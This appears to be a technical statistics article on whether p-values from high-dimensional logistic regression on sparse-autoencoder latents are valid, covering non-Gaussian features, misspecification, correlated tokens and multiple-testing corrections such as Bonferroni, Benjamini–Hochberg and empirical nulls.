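Sur and colleagues repeated their main simulation with features that take the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, again at κ = 0.3. With the a(κ) rescaling, 5.02% of the p-values fell below 5%, 0.11% below 0.1% and 0.010% below 0.01%. A formal test detected no departure from uniformity (p = 0.19).

To test features closer to real data, Zhao and colleagues simulated genetic variants, which take the values 0, 1 and 2 and are correlated with their neighbours on the chromosome. Each dataset had 5,000 examples and 1,454 features (κ = 0.29), 100 of which had real effects. The rescaled likelihood-ratio p-value for one null feature was below 0.05 in 4.94% of 5,000 datasets and below 0.01 in 0.94%.

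They also used real measurements of 4,898 wines, with 11 features and a label for high quality. Acidity had a weight of −6.18 in the full sample and a median weight of −10.58 in random subsamples of about 42 wines (κ = 0.26). This confirms that the bias away from zero occurs outside simulations, but subsamples this small can't test the theory's exact numbers.

### Why the shape of a single feature matters so little

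The Bartlett correction gives the first-order inflation of the statistic under the global null, and its formula doesn't require Gaussian features. It depends on the leverages, which for uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1 are approximately $\|x_i\|^2/n$, the squared length of the example's feature vector divided by n. Substituting this into the formula gives an inflation of $1+\alpha_j/n$ for feature *j*, with

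$$\alpha_j\approx\mathbb E\left[\|x\|^2x_j^2\right]-\tfrac12\mathbb E\left[x_j^4\right].$$

If the features are independent and each has fourth moment K, then $\alpha_j\approx p-1+K/2$. The number of features contributes about p/n to the inflation, which stays constant as the dataset grows at fixed κ, while their fourth moment contributes K/(2n), which goes to zero.

The result is different if the features share a scale. Suppose each example's vector is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random number ζ with $\mathbb E[\zeta^2]=1$, which makes its distribution elliptical. The features are then uncorrelated but not independent, because they all tend to be large in the same examples. With $\omega=\mathbb E[\zeta^4]$, the formula gives $\alpha_j\approx\omega\,(p+\tfrac12)$, so the shared scale multiplies p by ω and its effect doesn't vanish.

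The table applies both formulas to 512 features and 4,096 examples.

| Features | Typical variation in squared length | First-order inflation |
|---|---|---|
| ±1, independent | 0% | 1.125 |
| Gaussian, independent | 6% | 1.125 |
| On in 1% of examples, independent | 44% | 1.137 |
| Multivariate t, 8 degrees of freedom | 71% | 1.188 |

If features follow a multivariate t distribution, which is elliptical and heavy-tailed, a 5% test that uses the Gaussian factor would reject about 5.6% of true null hypotheses. Independent latents that are active in 1% of sentences would hardly change the average inflation.

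### Heavy tails in simulations

In *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Zhao and Candès tested features drawn from a multivariate t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom. They used 4,000 examples and 400 features, 50 of which had real effects. The estimated weight of a null feature had a standard deviation of 1.327. The software's standard error averaged 1.232, and the Gaussian theory of Zhao and colleagues predicted 1.259, which corrects less than a third of the software's underestimate.

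The likelihood-ratio correction probably does better than this comparison suggests. The theory predicts 1.259 for Gaussian features, but the software computes its standard error from the actual features. The squared Wald statistic is therefore too large by a factor of about (1.327/1.232)² = 1.16. The Gaussian rescaling factor for this problem is about 1.15, so dividing the statistic by it would leave a rejection rate close to 5%.

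The second example uses independent features drawn from a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed and skewed. With 400 examples and 40 features, 95% intervals from the Gaussian theory covered a real effect only 88.7% of the time. The estimated weight is approximately a weighted average of the feature's values, and averages of skewed values become normal slowly. With 4,000 examples and 400 features, the estimates were close to normal.

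A rarely active latent also has a skewed distribution. The error of the normal approximation grows roughly with the skewness divided by the square root of n. This ratio is 0.23 both for the Pareto features at n = 400 and for an on-off latent active in 18 of 4,096 sentences.

The paper's remedy is to simulate the null distribution using the observed features. The analyst shrinks the fitted weights until the signal strength they imply matches the estimate, then repeatedly draws new labels from the shrunken model and refits the regression. The spread of the refitted weights reflects the actual distribution of the features. In the Pareto example, the resulting intervals covered the true weight 95.7% of the time.

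Standard bootstraps fail here. In the multivariate t example, their 95% intervals covered a real effect only 71% or 76% of the time. One kind of bootstrap simulates labels from the unshrunken weights, which exaggerates the signal. The other resamples the examples, and each resample contains only about 63% of the original examples, which raises κ by a factor of 1.58.

Neither paper tests features that are mostly zero. Each latent probably resembles a Pareto feature, because it is skewed and rarely large. Together, the latents may also resemble the multivariate t, because some sentences activate many more latents than others. An analyst can check for this unevenness by computing the leverages $h_i$ from a linear regression on the latents. Under the global null, the average inflation is roughly $1+\frac1p\sum_ih_i^2$, which equals 1 + κ if all the leverages are equal.

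### What the universality theorems prove

A universality theorem states that some property of a fitted model is the same for Gaussian and non-Gaussian features with matching means and covariances. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, distinguish three such properties: the model's error rate, the distribution of its score on a new example, and the distribution of the fitted weights. A p-value for one latent depends on the distribution of the fitted weights, but most theorems concern the error rate.

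Results about error rates don't easily extend to p-values, which depend on much smaller differences in loss. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 2n times the difference between two average training losses. With 4,096 sentences, a statistic of 3.84 corresponds to a difference of about 0.0005, while a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. A theorem that two average losses converge doesn't rule out differences of order 1/n, which are large enough to change the p-value.

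The results closest to inference are for linear models with independent features. El Karoui (2013), in *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators*, proved that earlier heuristic formulas for robust regression hold for such features even when they aren't Gaussian. Han and Shen (2022), in *Universality of regularized regression estimators in high dimensions*, cover ridge regression, robust regression and the lasso, whose penalty on absolute weights sets many of them to zero. Their results require enough finite moments and a proof that no single weight has a very large error. They also show that a debiased lasso estimate remains asymptotically normal, which justifies p-values in linear models with independent non-Gaussian features.

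These results require the features to be independent. Han and Shen construct features that are uncorrelated and have equal variances but are still dependent. Even ordinary least squares has a different error with these features than with Gaussian ones, because the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix depend on more than the features' means and covariances.

Recent work replaces the assumption of independence with a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any smooth function of the features by a constant times its average squared slope. Some dependent features satisfy it, including smooth transformations of Gaussian variables. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, also preserves the inequality. But a latent that jumps from zero to a minimum positive value violates it, because a function can rise entirely inside the gap, so that it varies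 across the data but has zero slope at every data point. The ±1 features violate it for the same reason, but the rescaled p-values still work for them, so the condition is stronger than necessary.

*A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators* (Louart, 2026) uses this inequality to prove that each fitted weight is asymptotically normal when p is proportional to n. The theorem requires a ridge-type penalty and a loss whose curvature never falls below a positive constant. The curvature of the logistic loss approaches zero as predictions become more confident, so the theorem doesn't cover logistic regression. The theorem also gives no formula for the weight's mean or variance, which are both needed to compute a p-value.

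Zhang, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*, do cover the logistic loss, for ridge-type penalties and the lasso. They prove that the score of a new example *x*, over repeated training sets, is approximately

$$x^\top\mu_*+\alpha_*Z,$$

where Z is standard normal and $\mu_*$ is proportional to the average fitted weights. The first term keeps the shape of the actual features, and only the second is always Gaussian. Under the global null, with balanced labels and no intercept, $\mu_*$ is zero, so the scores are Gaussian whatever the features look like. This helps explain why a(κ) survives a change of features. When there is signal, the corrections of Sur and Candès assume Gaussian scores, and an accurate probe on two well-separated groups of activations produces scores with two peaks. Yaakoubi and colleagues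 show a similar failure on images of handwritten digits, where predictions based on Gaussian scores gave the wrong error rate.

The lasso version of Zhang and colleagues' theorem also requires that no weighted sum of the features be close to zero too often. A single latent that is off in 99% of sentences violates this. The theorem concerns scores rather than weights, and Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the lasso's fitted weights aren't asymptotically normal even though the data are Gaussian.

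None of these theorems gives the null distribution of the likelihood-ratio statistic in an unpenalised logistic regression with non-Gaussian features. Zhao and colleagues expect their result to extend to light-tailed features, but list exactly which distributions it covers as an open question. For latents, the evidence consists of simulations on similar features and the first-order calculation above.

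### Random features and the Gaussian equivalent of a ReLU

Neuron activations are nonlinear functions of a layer's inputs, and there is a well-developed theory for the case where the weights inside the neurons are random. Feature *k* is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k^\top x)$, with a random direction $w_k$ and a Gaussian input *x*. If $g=w_k^\top x$ has variance 1, the feature splits into three uncorrelated parts:

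$$\mathrm{ReLU}(g)=0.399+0.5\,g+0.301\,e.$$

The constant is the feature's mean, $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$, and the coefficient 0.5 is the feature's covariance with *g*. The remainder *e* has mean 0 and variance 1, so its squared coefficient is the variance left over. Since ReLU(g)² has mean 0.5, that variance is 0.5 − 0.399² − 0.5² = 0.301².

The remainder *e* is determined by *g*, but in high dimensions it behaves like noise. Most of it is quadratic in *g*, so the correlation between two neurons' remainders is roughly the square of the correlation between their inputs. With 512 inputs, two random directions typically have a correlation of about 0.04, so the remainders have a correlation of about 0.002. Gaussian equivalence replaces each *e* with independent Gaussian noise, which turns the nonlinear features into noisy linear ones to which the Gaussian theory applies.

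Han and Shen credit Hu and Lu with proving this equivalence for training and test error, so that proof doesn't cover p-values for single coefficients either.

The replacement can also change which null hypotheses are true. Suppose the label depends on the size of $w_1^\top x$ but not on its sign. The first feature has a correlation of 0.52 with that size, all of which comes from the remainder. The Gaussian equivalent replaces the remainder with independent noise, so an informative feature appears to be null. This is unlikely with random weights, because no neuron's direction would happen to match the one that determines the label. But training tends to align neurons with whatever predicts the label. Yaakoubi and colleagues point to several settings in which a fitted model aligns with the structure of the data, so the usual argument for Gaussian scores no longer applies.

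A test can still be valid when its features are learned. If a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on other text and without the sentiment labels, each latent is a fixed function of the sentence, and the test's validity depends only on the latent's distribution. Using the evaluation labels to train or choose the latents makes the p-values invalid, whatever the distribution.

### Adding squares and products

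An analyst who suspects a nonlinear relation may add squares and pairwise products of the features to the regression. With *d* inputs, this gives d(d + 3)/2 columns. For 100 inputs that is 5,150 columns, more than the 4,096 sentences, so κ = 1.26 and the classes are separable. Cubic terms would bring the total to 176,850. Even with labels assigned by coin flip, a finite estimate is likely only up to about 62 inputs (2,015 columns).

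With 30 inputs there are 495 columns and κ is 0.12. The columns are all functions of the same 30 numbers, so they tend to be large in the same examples. For independent Gaussian inputs, the squared length of the expanded vector typically varies by 51% between examples, compared with 6% for 495 independent Gaussian features. This raises the first-order inflation from 1.12 to about 1.15.

Higher powers of a variable can cause larger problems. Chardon and colleagues use Vandermonde matrices, whose columns are successive powers of one variable, to build the worst cases for the omnibus likelihood ratio, where the extra factor log(en/p) is needed.

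### When the label doesn't follow a logistic curve

If the logistic model is wrong, there are no true weights to test. As n grows with p fixed, the fitted weights converge to the values $\beta^*$ that make the average of $x(y-\pi)$ zero, where π is the fitted probability. A weight of zero in $\beta^*$ no longer means the feature is irrelevant given the others. For example, a feature distributed symmetrically around zero has a weight of zero if the label depends only on its absolute value.

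For a study of latents, the opposite error is worse. Suppose latent A takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the probability of a positive label is 50% when A is 0 and 80% when A is 1 or 2. Latent B is on in a random half of the sentences where A is 2, and off in all other sentences. Once A is known, B adds no information about the label.

In the logistic model, the log-odds change by the same amount when A goes from 0 to 1 as when it goes from 1 to 2, so the model predicts about 87% for the sentences where A is 2 and B is off. B's weight converges to about −0.49, because that lowers the prediction to the correct 80% in the sentences where B is on. With 4,096 sentences, the weight's standard error is about 0.13, so a typical p-value is about 0.0001, and more data makes it smaller.

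This error can't occur when the features are jointly Gaussian. The part of a Gaussian feature that the others can't predict is independent of them. If the feature is irrelevant given the others, that part is also independent of the label, so the feature's weight in $\beta^*$ is zero whatever the true curve is. Latents lack this guarantee because other latents may predict them nonlinearly, as A predicts B.

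Even when the weight in $\beta^*$ is exactly zero, the chi-square limit is wrong. Let

$$A=\mathbb E\left[\pi(1-\pi)\,xx^\top\right],\qquad B=\mathbb E\left[(y-\pi)^2\,xx^\top\right].$$

A is the average curvature of the log-likelihood and B is the actual variance of its slope. The two are equal if the model is correct. If it isn't, the variance of $\hat\beta$ is approximately $A^{-1}BA^{-1}/n$, and

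$$2\Lambda_j\xrightarrow{d}\frac{[A^{-1}BA^{-1}]_{jj}}{[A^{-1}]_{jj}}\,\chi^2_1.$$

For an irrelevant Gaussian feature, the factor simplifies to the mean squared residual divided by the mean of π(1 − π). This ratio can be below 1. For example, if the probability of a positive label jumps from 10% to 90% as another Gaussian feature passes zero, the ratio is about 0.88, and a 5% test rejects only 3.7% of the time. The single-fit formula for the rescaling factor reduces to the same ratio when κ is small, because it uses the observed residuals. With Gaussian features, the formula can therefore also correct for a wrong curve.

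The general remedy is the sandwich variance, which estimates A and B separately:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\beta)=(X^\top\hat WX)^{-1}\left[\sum_i(y_i-\hat\pi_i)^2x_ix_i^\top\right](X^\top\hat WX)^{-1}.$$

A Wald test with this variance is valid for testing $\beta^*_j=0$ when p is fixed and n is large. It can't help with latent B in the example, because B's weight in $\beta^*$ isn't zero.

The sandwich variance estimate is also biased in high dimensions, because fitting shrinks the residuals. For example, in linear regression with constant noise variance σ², the expected squared residual of example *i* is $\sigma^2(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ is its leverage. If all leverages are equal, the sandwich variance is on average 1 − κ times the correct value, and the test is off by the same factor as the chi-square test in linear regression.

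No published correction handles both a wrong curve and a large κ for the likelihood-ratio test with general features. Zhao and colleagues list robustness to a wrong model as an open question. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues doesn't assume that the labels follow a logistic model, but it describes only the scores.

### Tokens from the same prompt

A dataset of 4,096 tokens may come from only 64 prompts, with 64 tokens each. If each token is given its prompt's label, the rows aren't independent, and the usual tests count the same information many times.

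The size of the error depends on the score statistic $\sum_i x_{ij}r_i$, where $r_i$ is the residual of token *i*. For a null feature, the correlation between two terms from the same prompt is the correlation between their feature values multiplied by the correlation between their residuals. Call this combined correlation ρ. If the label is constant within each prompt and no feature matters, the residuals are almost perfectly correlated, so ρ is about equal to the correlation of the feature values. With T tokens per prompt, the variance of the sum is 1 + (T − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent rows. The data therefore carry about as much information as

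$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. The last column of the table gives the rejection rate of an ordinary 5% test for a null feature, without the effect of κ.

| Combined correlation ρ | Effective number of tokens | κ for 100 features | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 0.024 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 2,513 | 0.040 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 561 | 0.18 | 47% |
| 1 | 64 | 1.56 | 81% |

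At ρ = 0.1, the ordinary statistic is too large by a factor of 7.3, whereas the number of features inflates it by a factor of only about 1.2 at κ = 0.18.

The effective sample size is only a rough guide in a joint regression. The formula assumes prompts of equal length, and ρ should be the average over all pairs of tokens in a prompt, since nearby tokens are usually more alike than distant ones. Each latent has its own ρ, so one dataset has many effective sample sizes. The effective κ roughly predicts the spread of the fitted scores, and so their overconfidence, but it doesn't predict the average leverage, which is still 100/4,096, or the separation boundary.

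Mallory, Huang and Austern (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence*, study ridge logistic regression on data grouped into independent blocks of fixed size, much as tokens are grouped into prompts. They prove that training and test error are the same as for Gaussian data with the same correlations, both within and between rows. If the rows in a block are dependent but uncorrelated, the errors are the same as for independent rows. This simplification doesn't apply to tokens in a prompt, which are usually correlated. The theorem also doesn't cover p-values, for the same reason that the other results on error don't.

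The standard correction is a sandwich variance that adds up the terms $x_ir_i$ within each prompt and then squares the totals. It allows any dependence within a prompt but needs many more prompts than features. The 64 prompt totals must add up to zero, because maximum likelihood makes the residuals uncorrelated with every feature. The middle matrix of the sandwich therefore has rank at most 63. With 100 features, the estimated variance of some combinations of weights is exactly zero, so a joint test is impossible and tests of single weights are unreliable. Using one row per prompt doesn't help, since 64 rows are too few to fit 100 weights. More tokens from the same prompts would add little, so a joint test of 100 features needs many more prompts.

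## How much does a small error in the null distribution matter across thousands of tests?

Small errors in the null distribution matter more when thousands of latents are tested, because the usual corrections lower the cutoff to a small fraction of a percent. At a 5% cutoff with κ = 1/8, the chi-square test rejects 6.7% of true null hypotheses. The same error in the statistic has a much larger relative effect at the lower cutoff.

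### Two error rates and two corrections

Suppose an analyst tests $m$ latents, and $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. The analyst makes $R$ discoveries, of which $V$ are false. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that $V$ is at least 1. The false discovery proportion is $V/R$, or zero if there are no discoveries, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is its average over repeated datasets. Controlling the FWER makes sense when even one false claim would be a serious problem. Controlling the FDR suits a screen whose discoveries will be checked again.

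The Bonferroni correction controls the FWER at level α by rejecting only p-values at or below α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

$$\text{FWER}\le\sum_{j\,\text{null}}\Pr\left(P_j\le\frac{\alpha}{m}\right)\le m_0\,\frac{\alpha}{m}\le\alpha.$$

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed the standard procedure for controlling the FDR in 1995. The analyst sorts the p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at or below αk/m, and rejects the null hypotheses for the *k* smallest. Here are both corrections for ten latents at α = 5%.

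| Rank *k* | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | p-value after dividing the statistic by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.095 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.13 to 0.90 | 0.030 to 0.050 | all above 0.2 |

Five p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni's cutoff is 0.005, so it keeps only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four. The second is above its own cutoff, but it is kept because the fourth is below its cutoff.

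If these p-values came from a regression with κ = 0.3 and no signal, the statistics would be too large by a factor of about 1.5. The last column corrects for this, and neither procedure then makes a discovery. Multiple-testing corrections could not have revealed the problem because they use only the p-values.

The proof for Benjamini–Hochberg also relies on valid p-values. Let $R_j$ be the number of discoveries if we replace $P_j$ with zero. The procedure rejects latent *j* exactly when $P_j\le\alpha R_j/m$, and in that case R equals $R_j$. Therefore

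$$\text{FDR}=\sum_{j\,\text{null}}\mathbb E\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{P_j\le\alpha R_j/m\}}{R_j}\right].$$

If the p-values are independent and exact, the event in the numerator has probability $\alpha R_j/m$ given the other p-values. The $R_j$ cancels, so each true null contributes $\alpha/m$, and summing over the $m_0$ true nulls gives $\alpha m_0/m$. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (Barber and Samworth, 2025) starts from this classical result.

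### How the error grows in the tail

Let L(u) be the probability that a null p-value falls at or below *u*, divided by *u*. An exact p-value has L(u) = 1 everywhere. Suppose instead that the statistic follows *a* times a chi-square, and let *c* be the chi-square cutoff that corresponds to *u*. Far out, the probability that a chi-square variable exceeds *c* is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi c)}\,e^{-c/2}$, so

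$$L(u)=\frac{\Pr(\chi^2_1>c/a)}{\Pr(\chi^2_1>c)}\approx\sqrt a\,\exp\left[\frac c2\left(1-\frac1a\right)\right].$$

The exponent is proportional to *c*, so a fixed percentage error in the statistic has a larger effect at a higher cutoff. The table gives exact values of L(u), including the factor 1.147 for 512 useless latents and 4,096 sentences.

| p-value cutoff *u* | Chi-square cutoff *c* | L(u) for *a* = 1.1 | *a* = 1.147 | *a* = 1.5 |
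|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.84 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.005 | 7.88 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.0005 | 12.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.00005 | 16.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 19 |
| 0.000005 | 20.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 39 |

The last row is the Bonferroni cutoff for 10,000 tests at the 5% level. If all the null hypotheses are true, the expected number of false discoveries should be 0.05, but it is 0.13 if the factor is 1.1 and 1.9 if the factor is 1.5. With independent tests, the FWER would be about 13% for a factor of 1.1 and 86% for a factor of 1.5.

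Dependence between tokens can produce much larger factors, such as the 7.3 for 64 tokens per prompt and a combined correlation of 0.1. At 7.3, about 9% of true nulls would pass the Bonferroni cutoff, which is roughly 900 false discoveries in 10,000 tests.

The cutoff *c* grows roughly like 2 log m. For small κ and no signal, *a* is about 1 + κ, so

$$L\left(\frac{\alpha}{m}\right)\approx e^{\kappa\log m}=m^{\kappa}.$$

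A single test at a fixed level is accurate if κ is small, but a Bonferroni correction across m tests is accurate only if κ log m is small. With 4,096 sentences, an analyst who tests one latent at the 5% level can include about 170 latents in the regression before the false positive rate is a tenth too high. If the analyst tests every latent in the regression with a Bonferroni correction, the limit is about 65 latents.

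Rescaling the chi-square reduces the error, but the rescaled p-values also need to be accurate far out in the tail. The theorem of Sur and colleagues describes the limit at a fixed cutoff, whereas the Bonferroni cutoff moves outward as m grows. Their simulation is too small to check accuracy there, because only two or three of its 480,000 null p-values should fall below 0.000005. In the simulations of Zhao and colleagues, the corrected likelihood-ratio test had a much larger relative error at the 0.5% level than at the 5% level.

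### The same error under Benjamini–Hochberg

Repeating the proof for Benjamini–Hochberg with inflated but independent p-values gives

$$\text{FDR}=\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j\,\text{null}}\mathbb E\left[L\left(\frac{\alpha R_j}{m}\right)\right].$$

The effect of the error therefore depends on the number of discoveries. With 10,000 tests at the 5% level, 100 discoveries put the p-value cutoff at 0.0005. If nearly all latents are null, about 5 of the 100 discoveries should be false. With a factor of 1.1, about 9 are false, and with a factor of 1.5, about 45 are. A search that finds many real effects has a higher cutoff, where the inflation is smaller.

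The worst case is a search with no real effects to find. With a factor of 1.5, the smallest p-value alone passes its cutoff in 86% of datasets. Each false discovery also makes the cutoff more lenient for the other tests. In a large search, the cutoff ends up near u = 0.00004, where L(u) reaches 1/α = 20. A million tests would then produce about 790 discoveries, all of them false.

The error varies from latent to latent, so some p-values may be too small and others too large. Barber and Samworth study "compound" p-values, which need to be valid only on average over the true nulls. With independent tests, the FDR is at most 1.93α, and they construct a case in which it reaches 7α/6. If the average exceeds its bound by a fraction ε at every cutoff, the FDR limit rises to 1.93α(1 + ε).

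A scaled chi-square has no such ε, because L(u) grows without limit as u shrinks. Barber and Samworth also consider an absolute error δ in the average probability, but their bound then applies to a modified proportion whose denominator is the number of discoveries plus mδ/α. For 10,000 tests, α = 5% and δ = 0.001, this adds 200 to the denominator. An error of this size is therefore tolerable in a search with thousands of discoveries, but the bound is of little use in one with 50.

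### How many tests can a normal approximation support?

Errors in the tail can also arise without a large regression. Fan, Hall and Yao (2007), in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests*, study separate t-tests of m means, each with n observations. They point out that a Bonferroni correction works only if the error in the p-values is much smaller than 1/m. For example, a t statistic of 6.7 from six observations has a p-value of 0.1% under the t distribution and about 0.000000002% under the normal.

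Their proof starts from a result about the tail of the t statistic. If the observations have skewness *s*, one tail is too heavy by a factor of about $\exp(|s|z^3/3\sqrt n)$ at a cutoff of *z*, and the other is too light by the same factor. For a two-sided test, the inflation is the average of the two:

$$L\approx\cosh\left(\frac{s\,z^3}{3\sqrt n}\right),\qquad\cosh x=\tfrac12(e^x+e^{-x}).$$

At the Bonferroni cutoff, *z* is roughly $\sqrt{2\log m}$, so the term in brackets is small if $(\log m)^{3/2}$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$, or equivalently if $\log m$ is much smaller than $n^{1/3}$. Fan, Hall and Yao prove this condition for both the normal and the t approximation.

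An exponential variable has a skewness of 2. With 4,096 observations, the formula gives a relative inflation in the false positive rate of 0.3% at the 5% level, but about 50% at the Bonferroni cutoff for 10,000 tests. With 1,000 observations, false positives at that cutoff would be almost four times as frequent as they should be.

When the test concerns a label, the skewness that matters is that of the feature multiplied by the residual. If the classes are balanced and no feature matters, the residuals are symmetric and this skewness is zero, however skewed the feature itself is. The skewness is no longer zero when one class is rare.

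The bootstrap estimates the null distribution by resampling the centred data. This reproduces the sample's skewness and so removes the leading error. Log m then only has to be much smaller than $n^{1/2}$. Fan, Hall and Yao prove this for bounded observations. Delaigle, Hall and Jin also find that the bootstrap corrects for skewness in the extreme tails (*Robustness and accuracy of methods for high dimensional data analysis*, 2010).

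Liu and Shao (2013) show in *Phase Transition and Regularized Bootstrap in Large Scale t-tests* that the same rates apply to Benjamini–Hochberg. When the features are skewed and real effects are rare, the FDR stays above its nominal level if log m grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$, and tends to 1 if log m grows faster. They also find that the ordinary bootstrap becomes very conservative with heavy-tailed data, and propose discarding extreme observations before resampling.

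These conditions allow m to be far larger than n. In a joint regression with fixed κ, κ log m must be small, which is a much stricter condition.

### Dependence between the tests

The Bonferroni bound holds under any dependence between the tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a larger p-value for a true null is never associated with smaller p-values in the other tests. Under arbitrary dependence among m tests, the FDR can be as high as α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), which is 9.8α for 10,000 tests. Dividing α by that sum restores the guarantee but considerably reduces power.

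Tests on latents are typically two-sided and correlated, and they may not satisfy the positive-dependence condition. In a joint regression on two near-duplicate latents, for example, the estimated weights are strongly negatively correlated. Benjamini–Hochberg can fail to control the FDR for correlated two-sided Gaussian tests, though statisticians long believed it controlled the FDR under any correlations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample, found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro, in which the FDR exceeds 0.0104 at a nominal level of 0.01. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) shows that the worst-case FDR is at least 1.26 times the nominal level when that level is 5%, and that this ratio grows without limit as the level shrinks.

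Both counterexamples are carefully constructed, and ordinary correlation mostly leaves the average alone. It makes individual datasets unreliable instead. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, writes the false discovery proportion of a single dataset as

$$\frac VR=\alpha\,\frac{m_0}{m}\cdot\frac{\hat G_0(\tau)}{\tau},$$

where τ is the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff and $\hat G_0(\tau)$ is the fraction of null p-values that fall below it in that dataset. Correlated null p-values rise and fall together, so this fraction can be far from τ. When a typical correlation is 0.1 and a fair share of the tests are discoveries, Sun finds that the average proportion shifts by about 1% of its nominal value, but its standard deviation is about 60% of that value.

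Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, ran 1,000 simulations, each with 3,000 tests, 300 of which had real effects, and with correlations copied from a breast cancer dataset. At a nominal level of 10%, the false discovery proportion averaged 9.1%. It averaged 3% in the 50 simulations where the test statistics were least spread out, and 29% in the 50 where they were most spread out.

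### What a histogram of p-values can show

An analyst with thousands of p-values can check the null distribution against the data. If every null hypothesis is true and the p-values are exact, their histogram should be flat. Real effects add a peak near zero. Other shapes indicate a problem, and they are common. *A field-wide assessment of differential expression profiling by high-throughput sequencing* classified 4,616 histograms from gene-expression studies and found that only 25% were flat with a peak near zero. Another 39% fell into a residual class of malformed shapes, such as humps in the middle.

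Breheny, Stromberg and Lambert (2018), in *p-Value Histograms*, divide the histogram into 20 bins and calculate how high each bar could rise by chance if the tests were independent. A bar above its limit may mean that the null distribution is wrong, but correlated features can also produce one because their p-values fall close together. Sparse latents can also make the histogram uneven when the test is valid, because a latent that is active in only a few sentences may have only a few possible p-values.

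The histogram is least useful for detecting the errors that matter most here. Breheny and colleagues warn that when unmodelled correlation between samples inflates the statistics, the result looks like an ideal histogram with plenty of signal. A rescaled chi-square produces the same shape. With 10,000 latents unrelated to the label and a scale factor of 1.147, the lowest bin would contain about 670 p-values instead of 500, well above the chance limit of about 536. The highest bin would contain about 467, and an analyst who used its height to estimate the share of true nulls would conclude that 7% of the latents are related to the label.

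### Estimating the null distribution from the data

Efron proposes replacing the theoretical null with an "empirical null". The analyst converts each test into a z-score, which should be standard normal under the null, and fits a normal distribution to the centre of the histogram. This requires that most z-scores near zero come from true nulls, and Efron assumes that at least 90% of the hypotheses are null. The analyst then computes every p-value using the fitted mean $\delta_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$ instead of 0 and 1.

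The method suits a joint regression well. If 2Λ follows *a* times a chi-square, its signed square root is normal with variance *a*, so $\sigma_0^2$ estimates the rescaling factor *a*. With Gaussian features, this factor is the same for every null latent, as pooling the tests requires.

In Efron's examples, the choice of null greatly changes the number of genes declared significant. In the breast cancer data, Benjamini–Hochberg at a 10% false discovery rate found 107 genes with the theoretical null and none with the empirical null. In an HIV dataset whose z-scores were narrower than the theoretical null predicts, switching to the empirical null raised the count from 22 to 180.

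The width of a histogram alone doesn't show what widened it. Correlation between tests makes $\sigma_0^2$ vary around 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 in the breast cancer data, so a value of 1.147 could easily arise there by chance. Unrecorded variables, such as the topic of a sentence, also widen the histogram by giving many latents a weak relation to the label. The empirical null treats these weak relations as part of the null, so the test checks whether a latent stands out from the bulk instead of whether its weight differs from zero.

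Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, determine when it is safe to estimate the null from the data. They assume independent tests and a normal null with unknown mean and variance, and they allow the real effects to be arbitrary. Their procedure estimates the mean by the median of the z-scores and the standard deviation by the median distance from that median, divided by 0.674. It performs as well as Benjamini–Hochberg with the true null if the number of real effects is much smaller than m/log m, where m is the number of tests. If there are many more real effects than m/log m, no procedure can guarantee both FDR control and the same power.

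The logarithm arises for the same reason as in κ log m. If a fraction *q* of the hypotheses are false, they can shift the estimated variance by a fraction of order *q*, which changes the tail probability by a factor of about $e^{q\log m}$, up to constants in the exponent. The exponent reaches order 1 when about m/log m hypotheses are false, which is about 1,090 for 10,000 latents and 82 for 512. These are rates, not exact limits, but a broad label such as sentiment could plausibly be related to more latents than that.

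The median-based estimate of $\sigma_0^2$ is less precise with fewer tests. With 512 independent tests, its standard error is about 10%, nearly as large as the 14.7% inflation it is supposed to correct. The formula for a(κ) is then more precise, if its assumptions hold. With 10,000 tests, the standard error of the median-based estimate is about 2%.

The fit also uses the centre of the histogram to predict the tail. This fails if latents have different factors, as they do when tokens from the same prompt are correlated. Suppose half of the null latents have a factor of 1 and the other half have a factor of 2. The theoretical null then gives about 125 times too many false positives at the Bonferroni cutoff for 10,000 tests. Fitting an empirical null gives a common factor of about 1.4, which still leaves about 14 times too many.

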